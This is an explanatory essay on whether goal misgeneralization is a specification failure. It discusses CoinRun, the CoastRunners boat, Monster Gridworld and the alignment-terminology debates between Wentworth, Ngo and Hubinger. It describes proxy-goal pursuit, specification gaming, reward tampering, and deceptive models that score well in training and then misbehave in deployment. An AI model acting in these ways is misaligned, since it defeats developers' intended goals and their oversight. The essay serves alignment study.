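# Is goal misgeneralization a specification failure if the designer's specification includes inductive biases?

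## What goal misgeneralization is and why inductive biases raise a problem for its definition

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, contrast it with specification gaming, in which a system scores well by doing something its designers did not want, because the feedback was flawed. In both cases the system competently does the wrong thing. On this account, specification gaming starts from a faulty specification, meaning whatever the designers laid down about the task, whereas goal misgeneralization can happen with a correct one.

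Whether goal misgeneralization is a specification failure depends largely on what the specification includes. Designers write the rule that gives feedback, but they also choose the training data, the neural network and the training algorithm, and each of these choices influences which goal the system learns. If these choices count as part of the specification, a system that learned the wrong goal may just have been badly specified. Researchers disagree about whether to count them, and the stock example is a small video game.

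### The CoinRun experiment

The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

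An agent learns such a game by reinforcement learning. It plays many times, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour that led to reward becomes more likely. The reward is a number the game returns, and in CoinRun it comes only from the coin. The rule that assigns the reward is one kind of scoring function, a term that also covers human ratings and any other rule for giving feedback on behaviour during training. The agent's policy is its way of turning what it observes (here, the pixels on the screen) into actions. Its training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often each kind occurs.

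Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which a coin worth 10 points always lay at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels where the coin lay in a random place that the agent could still reach. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met afterwards. The agent still avoided the obstacles and travelled the length of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It often missed the coin and carried on to the end, though it sometimes ran into it by accident.

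The natural description is that the agent had learned to reach the far right of the level. This is a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Koch and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour. They ascribe a goal to an agent when doing so helps predict what the agent will do, without assuming that the network explicitly represents that goal.

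A replication suggests how little the coin mattered. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and ran it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained script that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could easily have come from dying and getting stuck less often. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper's main purpose is to promote a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI, but the comparison does not depend on the remedy. The percentages are not comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, who scored their agents differently.

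Koch and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which the coin was placed randomly 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and tested every agent on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted failures of skill, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still finds goal misgeneralization in games of this kind, and similarly confirms that its agents play well for the proxy goal on levels where the proxy and intended goals require different actions.) Goal misgeneralization became rarer as the share of randomly placed coins rose, and 2% was already enough to reduce it greatly.

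The incentive behind that change was tiny. Judging by the replication, an agent that always heads right still collects the coin in about 59% of randomized levels. If one training level in fifty has a randomly placed coin, an agent that ignores the coin loses reward in at most 41% of those levels, or about 0.8% of all training levels. This estimate is rough because the two teams' set-ups differed, but a gap of under one percent in training reward was enough to change which goal most agents learned, while the reward function, network and training algorithm stayed the same.

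Specification gaming looks different. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, the designers of an agent for the boat-racing game CoastRunners wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it with the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

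A designer can tell the two failures apart by checking the agent's score on the reward function. The boat scored very well on the reward its designers had written, while the CoinRun agent scored badly on its reward once the coin had moved, even though the reward function contained no error.

### Why the agent learned to go right

The reward function alone cannot explain what the CoinRun agent learned. On every ordinary training level, the agent gets the coin when it reaches the end, so a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand wall would earn identical rewards.

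In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a neural network by its parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of the parameters, written θ, gives a function f_θ from inputs to outputs; in a game, that function is the policy. Training selects a setting using a scoring function s(f_θ, D_train), which measures how well f_θ does on the training data D_train. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both do well on D_train but behave differently on the test data, D_test. In CoinRun, θ₁ might give the policy that seeks the coin and θ₂ the one that runs right. Since the score does not distinguish between them, Shah and colleagues attribute which one training produces to the model's inductive biases and to random effects, such as the parameters' random initial values.

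An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6 with 8, because they have the rule 2n in mind. The rule 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3) also fits these three numbers exactly, since the added product is zero for n = 1, 2 and 3, but it continues with 14. The data don't favour either rule, but a preference for simple formulas favours 2n, and therefore 8.

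In machine learning, the preference comes partly from the network's structure, which makes some functions easier to represent than others. It also comes partly from the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters step by step, because this process reaches some settings more easily than others. The preference operates even if nobody writes it down.

Designers also cannot avoid the matter by building a learner without any bias, as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. This definition covers everything from the form of the network to the order of the search.

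A small example shows why some such basis is necessary. Suppose a program must sort ten objects into "yes" and "no", has the correct labels for seven of them, and treats all sortings that agree with those labels as equally good. There are 2³ = 8 ways to sort the remaining three objects. Four of them put the eighth object under "yes" and four put it under "no", and the same is true of the ninth and tenth. More labels do not help, because even with nine objects labelled, two sortings remain, and they disagree about the tenth. The program can repeat its examples, but it has no grounds for labelling a new object either way. To generalize at all, it must favour some sortings for a reason that the examples do not supply.

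For the CoinRun agent, the unlabelled object is a level with the coin in the middle. Any systematic behaviour there depends partly on the agent's inductive bias, which the designers could have replaced only with a different bias.

Koch and colleagues found a sign of this inside their agent. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the remaining reward. Both used the same layers to process the image. The researchers compared the critic's estimates across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor whose moves matched the critic's estimates would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the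 actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

The same training thus produced two proxy goals, "get to the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to the two parts' differing inductive biases. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the two parts also learn from different signals: the critic learns to predict reward, and the actor learns to do well according to the critic's predictions.

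Koch and colleagues name three preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The training situations must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, some proxy must track the reward in training, and the two must diverge afterwards. They argue that the first two hold for almost every realistic task, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the model's inductive biases lead it towards a proxy that later diverges. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they say a model should be more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, gives a signal more often, or is easier to predict. They conjecture that the CoinRun agent learns "always go right" because it is such a simple pattern of action, but they did not test this separately.

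A later version of their paper describes the problem as underspecification, meaning that several different solutions satisfy everything the designers have specified. Ordinary CoinRun training, for example, leaves open which feature of a level earns the reward. The later version concludes that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in such cases if the algorithm's inductive biases do not match the intended behaviour.

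When the training levels left the two goals tied, inductive bias decided which one the agent learned, but the very slight advantage the coin gained from random placement in 2% of levels was enough to override that bias in most cases. So the bias towards running right was real but weak, at least in this game. Experiments on other systems would be needed to tell whether their biases are as easy to override.

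### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Many researchers classify failures of this kind using a scheme that Pedro Ortega and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed in 2018. It distinguishes the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (what they actually build the system with) and the revealed objective (what best describes the system's behaviour). Ortega and colleagues call all three "specifications", but "objective" is less confusing here because the meaning of "specification" is in dispute.

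Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the scheme with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal objective is for the mug to arrive in good time without anything breaking. The design objective might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and wrong placement. The robot's behavior in practice reveals the third objective, which may match neither of the others.

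Outer misalignment is the common label for a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives. In the boat race, for example, the designers wanted the agent to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets. Inner misalignment is the label for a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. CoinRun is usually classified as inner misalignment because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but it ran to the wall instead.

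That placement takes the design objective to be the reward function and nothing more. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the CoinRun goal correctly specified in the stated sense that taking the coin earns a reward and nothing else does. In that sense the claim is true, because the rule gives the right reward even on a level with the coin in the middle. But in ordinary training the agent never got feedback on such a level, and all the feedback it did get fit the goal of reaching the end equally well. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin from such evidence, but they think this is exactly what makes the problem hard.

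Taken literally, "what they actually build the system with" covers more than a reward function, since the designers of a CoinRun agent also build it with a set of levels. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the design of the reward. By that usage, the levels with the coin always at the end are part of the specification, and arguably the faulty part. Yet Krakovna, Uesato, Ramana Kumar and Zachary Kenton worked on both that article and the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, which takes the intended goal from the scoring function and describes goal misgeneralization as something that happens even when the specification is correct. The two usages serve different purposes and neither is a mistake, but a reader who moves from one text to the other will find the same failure classified differently.

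In an endnote, Rudner and Toner mention an even wider usage, in which "specification" can also refer to other parts of designing and training a system, such as the specification of the model, but they set those parts aside. The choice of model is one source of inductive bias.

The design objective can therefore be read in at least three ways. A feedback-only specification consists of the scoring function. A feedback-and-data specification adds the training situations to which that function is applied. A whole-setup specification also includes the network, the optimizer and the other sources of inductive bias. The agents trained with 0% and 2% random coins had the same specification only on the first reading.

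An obvious difficulty with the widest reading is that designers can choose a network without knowing what it will learn. Koch and colleagues left open which proxy goals agents are most likely to pick up, so they can hardly have chosen their network to express a view about coins and walls. Still, their choice of network and optimizer helped determine which of two goals the agent learned, because the reward didn't distinguish between them. If the reward was right and the rest of the design led the agent past the coin, was the specification correct?

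## The view that correct feedback means a correct specification

On the standard view, the CoinRun designers specified their task correctly because their rule rewarded what they wanted on every level. The mistake was in what the agent learned from it.

The best reason for this view is that a specification should let people check whether a system has met it. A reward function does this by scoring a record of how an agent played a level, which shows whether the agent did what the designers were rewarding. A network or an optimizer provides no such check. An agent can act against its reward function, but it is hard to see how it could act against the inductive biases that shaped it, so a specification that included them would be hard to violate.

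The view also helps designers choose a remedy. If the reward function is wrong, they should rewrite it. Rewriting CoinRun's reward function would achieve nothing, so the designers have to change something else, such as the levels.

### Capabilities and goals in Shah and colleagues' definition

In the model of Shah and colleagues, two parameter settings both score well in training and then behave differently. This covers any failure to generalize, including an agent that falls into a pit. Shah and colleagues add two definitions to pick out the cases where the agent keeps the skill but loses the goal.

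A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning a language model might just mean rewording the prompt, while other systems might need a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does well at that goal there without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting, a model is capable of the intended goal, behaves inconsistently with it, and behaves consistently with some other goal. The scoring function s determines the intended goal. The CoinRun agent meets the first condition if, as seems likely, a little further training would teach it to fetch coins wherever they are. It meets the other two because it misses the coin but does very well at reaching the end of the level.

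Two parts of this definition are loose. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it doesn't define "quickly" precisely. The requirement of "some other goal" is too easy to meet, because any behaviour is consistent with the goal of behaving in exactly that way. For example, an agent that falls into the first pit on every level performs very well if its goal is to fall into the first pit. A stricter definition would have to exclude contrived goals.

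### Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the CoinRun paper, compares two explanations of what a system did. In the first, the system is an agent that chooses its actions to obtain some reward. In the second, it is a device that responds to each input in a fixed way without aiming at anything.

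The record of what the system did is a trajectory, written τ. For every candidate reward function R, the researchers work out how probable τ would be if an agent were pursuing R. They then average these probabilities, giving each R a weight η_agt(R) that expresses how plausible it was beforehand. They do the same for every candidate device d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

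Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The prior gives very little weight to a goal contrived to fit one run, so such a goal adds very little to p_agt. The same calculation ranks the candidate reward functions by how well they explain the run, which gives a best guess at the goal the policy is pursuing.

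Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid in which a system can move up, down, left or right. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, all equally weighted. The candidate devices could detect only what kind of cell lay directly ahead. The researchers constructed four kinds of trajectory:

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
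| Goes straight to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it happens upon one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. For the system that goes to the old place, the gap of about 16 means the agent explanation is millions of times more probable than the device explanation. For the wanderer, the device explanation is only slightly better than the agent explanation.

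This validation is modest because the researchers generated the trajectories by rule, choosing them to resemble the behaviour of their trained agents, and the set of candidate goals was small enough to list. They acknowledge that sensible prior weights over goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition is therefore more useful for clarifying what they mean than for diagnosing a real system.

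The two definitions also classify some cases differently. Suppose the coin sits on a ledge that the agent can reach only with a jump it has not learned and could not learn quickly, and the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent is goal-directed and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues' definition excludes it, because the agent lacks a skill that the intended goal requires.

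However, both definitions take the intended goal from the feedback. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward R the "intended objective", and Shah and colleagues use s. Neither definition includes a separate term for what the designers wanted. Both therefore assume that the specification is correct, so applying them cannot test whether it is.

### Using the score to separate the two failures

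In the gridworld, the agent explanation fits both the system that goes to the goal's old location and the one that finds the goal wherever it is equally well. Only the reward distinguishes them. Langosco and colleagues also use the reward to distinguish goal misgeneralization (low reward, as with the CoinRun agent) from specification gaming (high reward, as with the boat).

A low score alone doesn't show goal misgeneralization, because an incompetent agent gets one too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore also looks at how well its agents did at the proxy goal. One of its games rewards a mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

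The distinction matters because making a system more capable, the usual remedy for incompetence, can worsen the effects of a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes this risk in a system that plans using one model of how its actions change the world and another of which outcomes bring reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world may only help the system reach the wrong outcomes more reliably.

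However, the score test has the strange consequence that identical agents can count as different kinds of failure. Suppose two teams train the same network on ordinary CoinRun levels. One team's rule gives 10 points for reaching the coin, and the other's gives 10 points for reaching the place where the coin always lies. The two rules give the same points at the same moments on every training level, so with the same random seed the teams would end up with identical agents. Both agents would run past a coin placed in the middle of a level. If both teams wanted the coin, the first would have a case of goal misgeneralization and the second a misspecified reward, even though the difference between their rules had no effect on training.

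A defender of the standard view can accept this, since two identical bridges can also differ in whether they meet their specifications if their engineers worked from different plans. But the example shows that the test compares an agent with a written rule and gives no information about how the agent came to be the way it is.

The test is less convincing when the score comes from a person. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn either to judge whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two goals produce different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

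If the scoring function is agreement with the engineer, a system that predicts the engineer gets a perfect score on the subtle code as well. Under the score test, its failure would then count as specification gaming, although every piece of feedback it received was correct. Friedl and colleagues treat it as misgeneralization. "Correct feedback" can mean that the rule gave the right answers in training or that it would give the right answers everywhere. CoinRun's reward function is correct in both senses, which is partly why it is such a clear example, but the engineer's labels are correct only in training.

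### Underspecified but not incorrect feedback

Shah and colleagues argue that the feedback in their examples was correct but underspecified. It was correct in that each piece rewarded what the designers wanted to reward in that situation, and underspecified in that all the pieces together fit more than one goal. Similarly, a teacher can mark every answer in a test correctly and still be unable to tell whether a pupil understood the method or memorized a shortcut that happens to work on those questions.

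One of their examples is a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster attacks while the agent has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that simply values shields does well in training. In the 200-step test, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, although the two behaved similarly over the first 25 steps. An agent trained on 100-step episodes was almost indistinguishable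 from the one trained on 200-step episodes.

The reward for apples and the penalty for attacks were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a correct reward function can leave the agent's goal undetermined. The case is also less artificial than CoinRun, where the experimenters moved the coin. Here the experimenters only let the game run for longer, and the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by outlasting the monsters. Still, the experimenters had chosen the 25-step limit for training, and training with a longer one removed the problem.

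In the other example, an agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a reward for entering the correct next sphere and a penalty for entering a wrong one. During training, it is accompanied by an expert bot that always visits the spheres in the right order and drops out at a random point in the episode. The agent learns to do about as well as the expert.

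The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it anyway and accumulated penalties. According to Shah and colleagues, it did far worse than a random policy. The agent's observations include its rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the penalties, stopped following and looked for the right order itself.

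A score far below chance is evidence that the agent kept some of its skills, because an agent that had lost them would enter right and wrong spheres alike. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also produced an ordinary failure of skill by flipping the agent's view vertically, which left it stuck near the edge of the map.

The training rewards were again correct and again fit two goals, because following the partner was nearly the same as visiting the spheres in order while the partner was an expert. But if this kind of underspecification made a specification faulty, nearly all specifications would be faulty, since feedback on a finite set of examples nearly always fits more than one goal. This is a good reason to distinguish "incorrect" from "underspecified", but a weaker reason to call an underspecified specification correct without qualification, since some gaps are much easier to foresee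 and close than others.

### Whether inductive bias can specify a goal

Friedl and colleagues give a general proof that correct feedback alone cannot rule out goal misgeneralization. Let U be the objective used in training and Ũ some other objective. They call a training environment ambiguous between the two if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in all the training situations. Suppose the environment is ambiguous and that, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Then a training method that might produce any agent that is optimal in training might produce one that pursues Ũ outside the training situations.

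The proof considers an agent that is optimal for U in training and for Ũ in new situations. This agent passes every test the training method applies, so the method could produce it. The result applies to perfectly optimal agents, which real agents are not, and it shows only that the failure may happen.

It also depends on the training method not favoring any of the agents that do equally well. Real training methods have inductive biases, which favor some of these agents over others. Friedl and colleagues describe a training strategy as an objective, a procedure for sampling data and a learning algorithm. Their result leaves open the possibility that better data or a better algorithm could secure the intended goal where the objective cannot.

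Langosco and colleagues come close to calling the choice of inductive bias part of specification. In one experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. They write that the correct reward function was not enough, and that more varied environments or a different inductive bias may be necessary "to specify" the intended behaviour. If an inductive bias can specify behaviour, it seems odd to leave it out of the specification.

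The wording alone does not settle much, because "specify" can simply mean "determine", and everyone in this debate agrees that inductive biases help determine what a system does. Elsewhere in the same paper, Langosco and colleagues describe reward specification as the problem of choosing a reward that captures the desired behaviour. They treat goal misgeneralization as a separate problem that can arise even if the reward function is perfect.

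The maze is a harder case for the standard view than CoinRun. CoinRun's rule clearly applies when the coin is in the middle of a level, because it is still a coin. But a rule that rewards reaching a yellow line does not settle whether a red line or a yellow gem should count instead. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The scoring function does not supply this intended goal, so it has to come from the designers' wishes. The claim that the specification was correct is thus weaker when someone has to decide how to extend the rule to a new situation than when the rule already covers it.

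### Google DeepMind's classification in 2025

The basic division is still standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes "goal misspecification" from "goal misgeneralisation" and uses the coin experiment to illustrate the second.

Google DeepMind, which employs Shah and several of the other researchers behind the 2022 definition, has since drawn the line a little differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) attribute specification gaming to a flawed specification, where the flaw may be in the reward function or the training data. They say goal misgeneralization can occur when the system's specification is underspecified.

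The title of Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper called the specification correct. The word "underspecified", which then described the feedback, now describes the specification itself. The two failures are still distinct, but as two ways a specification can fall short. This is a real concession to people who regard goal misgeneralization as a specification failure, although it doesn't count the network and optimizer as part of the specification.

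The 2025 paper divides the causes of misalignment that lie within a system or its training into incorrect inputs, such as the data and reward function, and flawed "cognition" that has other causes, such as inductive biases. It adds that the two may not be clearly separable. The two failures can also occur together. The paper cites an experiment in which AI systems trained in environments that allowed minor specification gaming, such as flattering the user, occasionally went on to tamper with the code for their own reward. It classifies this result as a combination of both failures.

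One of the paper's hypothetical cases is harder to classify. Developers reward an AI system that writes software according to how many of its proposed changes they deploy. The system learns to get changes deployed instead of learning to write good code, and once it has more freedom, it deploys large amounts of poor code. The paper lists the reward among the possible incorrect inputs, because the developers rewarded changes with subtle faults. It later uses the same case to illustrate goal misgeneralization, because both goals fit the training information and inductive biases determine which of them generalizes. By the score test, this would be specification gaming, since the reward counts deployed changes and the system deploys many.

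## The view that the whole training setup is the specification

An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the wall earns full reward on every ordinary CoinRun level. If the designers' choices fully rewarded this behaviour, it is hard to see how they had specified something else. People who reason this way treat the reward function as one part of the specification and don't think a correct one can make up for mistakes in the other parts.

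### Wentworth's argument about optimal policies

In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that a training objective is a good stand-in for what the designers want if every policy that does well in training also does well in deployment, meaning wherever people use the system afterwards. A single policy that does well in training and badly in deployment is enough to show outer misalignment.

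The argument then takes two steps. Training is a search for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

π* = argmax_π E_train[Σ_t r_t | π]

Here r_t is the reward at time step t, and the expectation covers only the training situations. Suppose the search returns a policy that acts against the designers' wishes. If that policy is optimal by this formula, the reward and the training situations together gave a bad policy the top score, which is outer misalignment. If it is not optimal, the optimizer missed a policy with a higher score. So if the objective and the environment are right, only imperfect optimization can produce a bad policy, and Wentworth limits inner misalignment to this case.

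Wentworth illustrates both cases with human evolution, treating reproductive success as the objective and our ancestors' surroundings as the training environment. Wanting birth control didn't reduce our ancestors' reproductive success, because they had no access to it. That desire does reduce reproductive success now, and Wentworth counts it as outer misalignment because success in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for success in the modern one. Masturbation was available to our ancestors, and Wentworth presumes that it was slightly wasteful. Humans fully optimized for that environment probably wouldn't do it, so it counts as inner misalignment. One commenter pointed to possible health benefits, which would make masturbation a bad example of inner misalignment but wouldn't undermine the distinction itself.

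By the same reasoning, running past the coin is like using birth control if the coin is always at the end of the training levels, because ignoring it doesn't reduce the training reward. If the coin is elsewhere in a few training levels, ignoring it reduces the reward slightly, and running past it is more like masturbation.

The argument depends on Wentworth's requirement that every optimal policy behave well. In ordinary CoinRun, the policy that seeks the coin and the policy that runs right are both optimal, so both would have to behave well. Another commenter thought it enough for some optimal policy to behave well, since hardly any realistic objective could meet the stricter requirement. The commenter imagined mazes whose exit doors are red in training but sometimes another colour later. A reward for reaching the exit is right even if the agent learns to look for red, whereas a reward for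 reaching red objects is wrong. The CoinRun designers specified their task correctly under this looser requirement but not under Wentworth's, because what they specified did not determine which of the two policies the agent would learn.

Which optimal policy the setup selects depends mostly on inductive bias. This suggests an intermediate requirement that the selected policy must behave well. Designers could meet it even if bad optimal policies existed, provided that the network and the optimizer steered training away from them. Wentworth did not state this requirement in the original post, but moved towards it when other researchers objected.

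### The exchange with Ngo and Hubinger

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's definition makes practically every failure an outer one. Designers can never simulate everything a system will encounter, and if the system does badly in an unfamiliar situation, then under the definition, the fault always lies in the objective and environment. Ngo added that one could blame the environment even for a fault that did show up in training, by arguing that the training data contained too few examples of it. A related objection is that a wide enough specification leaves nothing to misgeneralize. Ngo preferred to call a behaviour an outer failure only if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded the behaviour highly.

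Wentworth answered that training and deployment need not be identical, but that "our architecture must be robust" to the distribution shifts that matter. His example was causal structure learning, a family of methods for working out which features of the data cause which others.

This reply goes further than the original argument because it makes designers responsible for choosing an architecture that generalizes well, in addition to the reward function and the set of levels. The formula for π* contains only rewards and training situations, so the architecture can affect the result only by limiting which policies the search considers or by influencing which of several optimal policies it returns.

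Evan Hubinger, who had helped to introduce the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", wanted to keep the architecture and the data out of it. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are pursuing what humans want. "Infinite data" here includes deployment. The model must do as well as possible on every data point it ever encounters. In effect, Hubinger replaces the training expectation in Wentworth's formula with one that covers everything:

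π* = argmax_π E_all[Σ_t r_t | π]

CoinRun's reward function passes this test because a policy that runs past coins is no longer optimal once the levels include coins in other places. The definition also makes inductive bias irrelevant. If the model has been trained on every situation, it has nothing left to generalize to, so it doesn't matter which solutions its biases favor among those that fit only part of the data.

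The two definitions disagree most sharply about deception. An AI system might get the highest possible training score while planning to misbehave once deployed. By Wentworth's argument, this is an outer failure. By Hubinger's definition, deception is never an outer failure, because a deceptive model must misbehave on some data point and so cannot be optimal on all of them.

Wentworth doubted that infinite data would fully resolve the problem of generalization. For example, a system might predict cancer from MRI scans, but a scan doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so in an infinite collection, identical scans would sometimes have different labels. The best prediction would then depend on how often each label occurred, which could differ between training and deployment. Wentworth added that a real learner's inductive biases also lead it to treat many different scans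 as equivalent, and that these biases and other built-in assumptions account for the vast majority of what it learns, measured in bits.

Hubinger can solve the problem of frequencies by judging a model on the situations it actually encounters, as the definition already does for reinforcement learning. The point about inductive bias is harder to answer, although it doesn't make the definition wrong. Hubinger's definition concerns only whether the objective would be right if learning were perfect, so someone training a system on finite data must still work out what the system will do in situations the data don't cover.

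Wentworth gave way on the terminology. In reply to Ngo, Wentworth agreed to divide the original notion of outer alignment into two parts: whether the reward function would give good policies a high score in deployment, and whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. Wentworth also accepted Hubinger's definition as valid, while asking what made it useful. An update at the end of the post grants that the other researchers divide the subject sensibly, though under misleading names, and restates the argument in their terms:

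outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment

Wentworth did not concede that a correct objective is enough. Someone still has to attend to the middle term, which a better reward function or a more thorough optimizer will not necessarily secure. The remaining dispute is whether securing it counts as specification.

### Scoring functions for whole policies and designers as optimizers

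The researcher who writes as davidad divides the problem in a similar way, and credits the division to Wentworth. The designers' first task is to define a scoring function J(π) whose best policies are desirable. Their second is to find a policy whose score is close to the best possible. If the designers succeed at both, they have a good policy:

|J(π) − max_π′ J(π′)| < ε ⟹ π is safe

Here J scores a complete policy, including what it would do in rare or unfamiliar situations. Ordinary training only estimates J from a finite sample. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level would score low on J, even if training never included such a level.

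A reader objected that this makes problems usually called inner misalignment, such as deception, part of specifying rewards. davidad replied that J only has to give a low score to a policy that does something bad in some situation, and does not have to detect deception. But this requires a realistic description of the situations that could arise, and davidad expects computing J to be extremely hard.

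This proposal requires more of a specification than the standard view does, but it doesn't count the network and the optimizer as part of the specification. They belong to the second task, where they help determine whether a policy that looks optimal on the sample is close to optimal overall. Someone who accepts davidad's division can therefore still say that CoinRun's reward function was right.

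A reply to Hubinger's post comes closer to the whole-setup view. Hubinger and colleagues had introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself optimizes for some objective, and "base optimizer" for the process that produces it. The commenter proposed treating the human designer as the base optimizer. The designer builds an agent to pursue an objective L, and the agent pursues L′, which may differ from L. The agent may then build a sub-agent that pursues L″. From the designer's position, the agent is already a mesa-optimizer, and the gap between L and L′ is inner misalignment.

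The commenter still assumed that the designer would supply L as a loss function, a formula for the error that training reduces. But if the designer is the one optimizing, it is natural to see the loss function, the data and the network as means to the same end, with no reason to call only one of them "the specification". Hubinger thought the commenter's picture was valid but unhelpful, because gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, isn't an agent and doesn't try to do anything. This criticism is fair against treating gradient descent as an agent with its own aims, but less fair against treating it as a tool the designer chose.

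### Inductive biases as terms of the objective

The whole-setup view would be easier to accept if all inductive biases resembled instructions. Some do, in that they are extra terms in the formula that training minimizes.

A simplified version of CoinRun shows how such a term can determine which goal an agent learns. Suppose an agent assigns a situation the value a·coin + b·wall, where "coin" is 1 if the agent has reached the coin and 0 otherwise, and "wall" is 1 if it has reached the end of the level and 0 otherwise. In training, the two are always equal, and the agent gets 1 point when both are 1. Every pair of numbers with a + b = 1 fits the rewards perfectly. With a very weak penalty proportional to a² + b², the best solution is a = b = 0.5, so the agent gives the coin and the wall equal weight. If the penalty is instead proportional to a² + 4b², with the same rewards and levels, the best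 solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, so the agent gives the coin four times as much weight as the wall.

Penalties of this kind are common. Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters slightly at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

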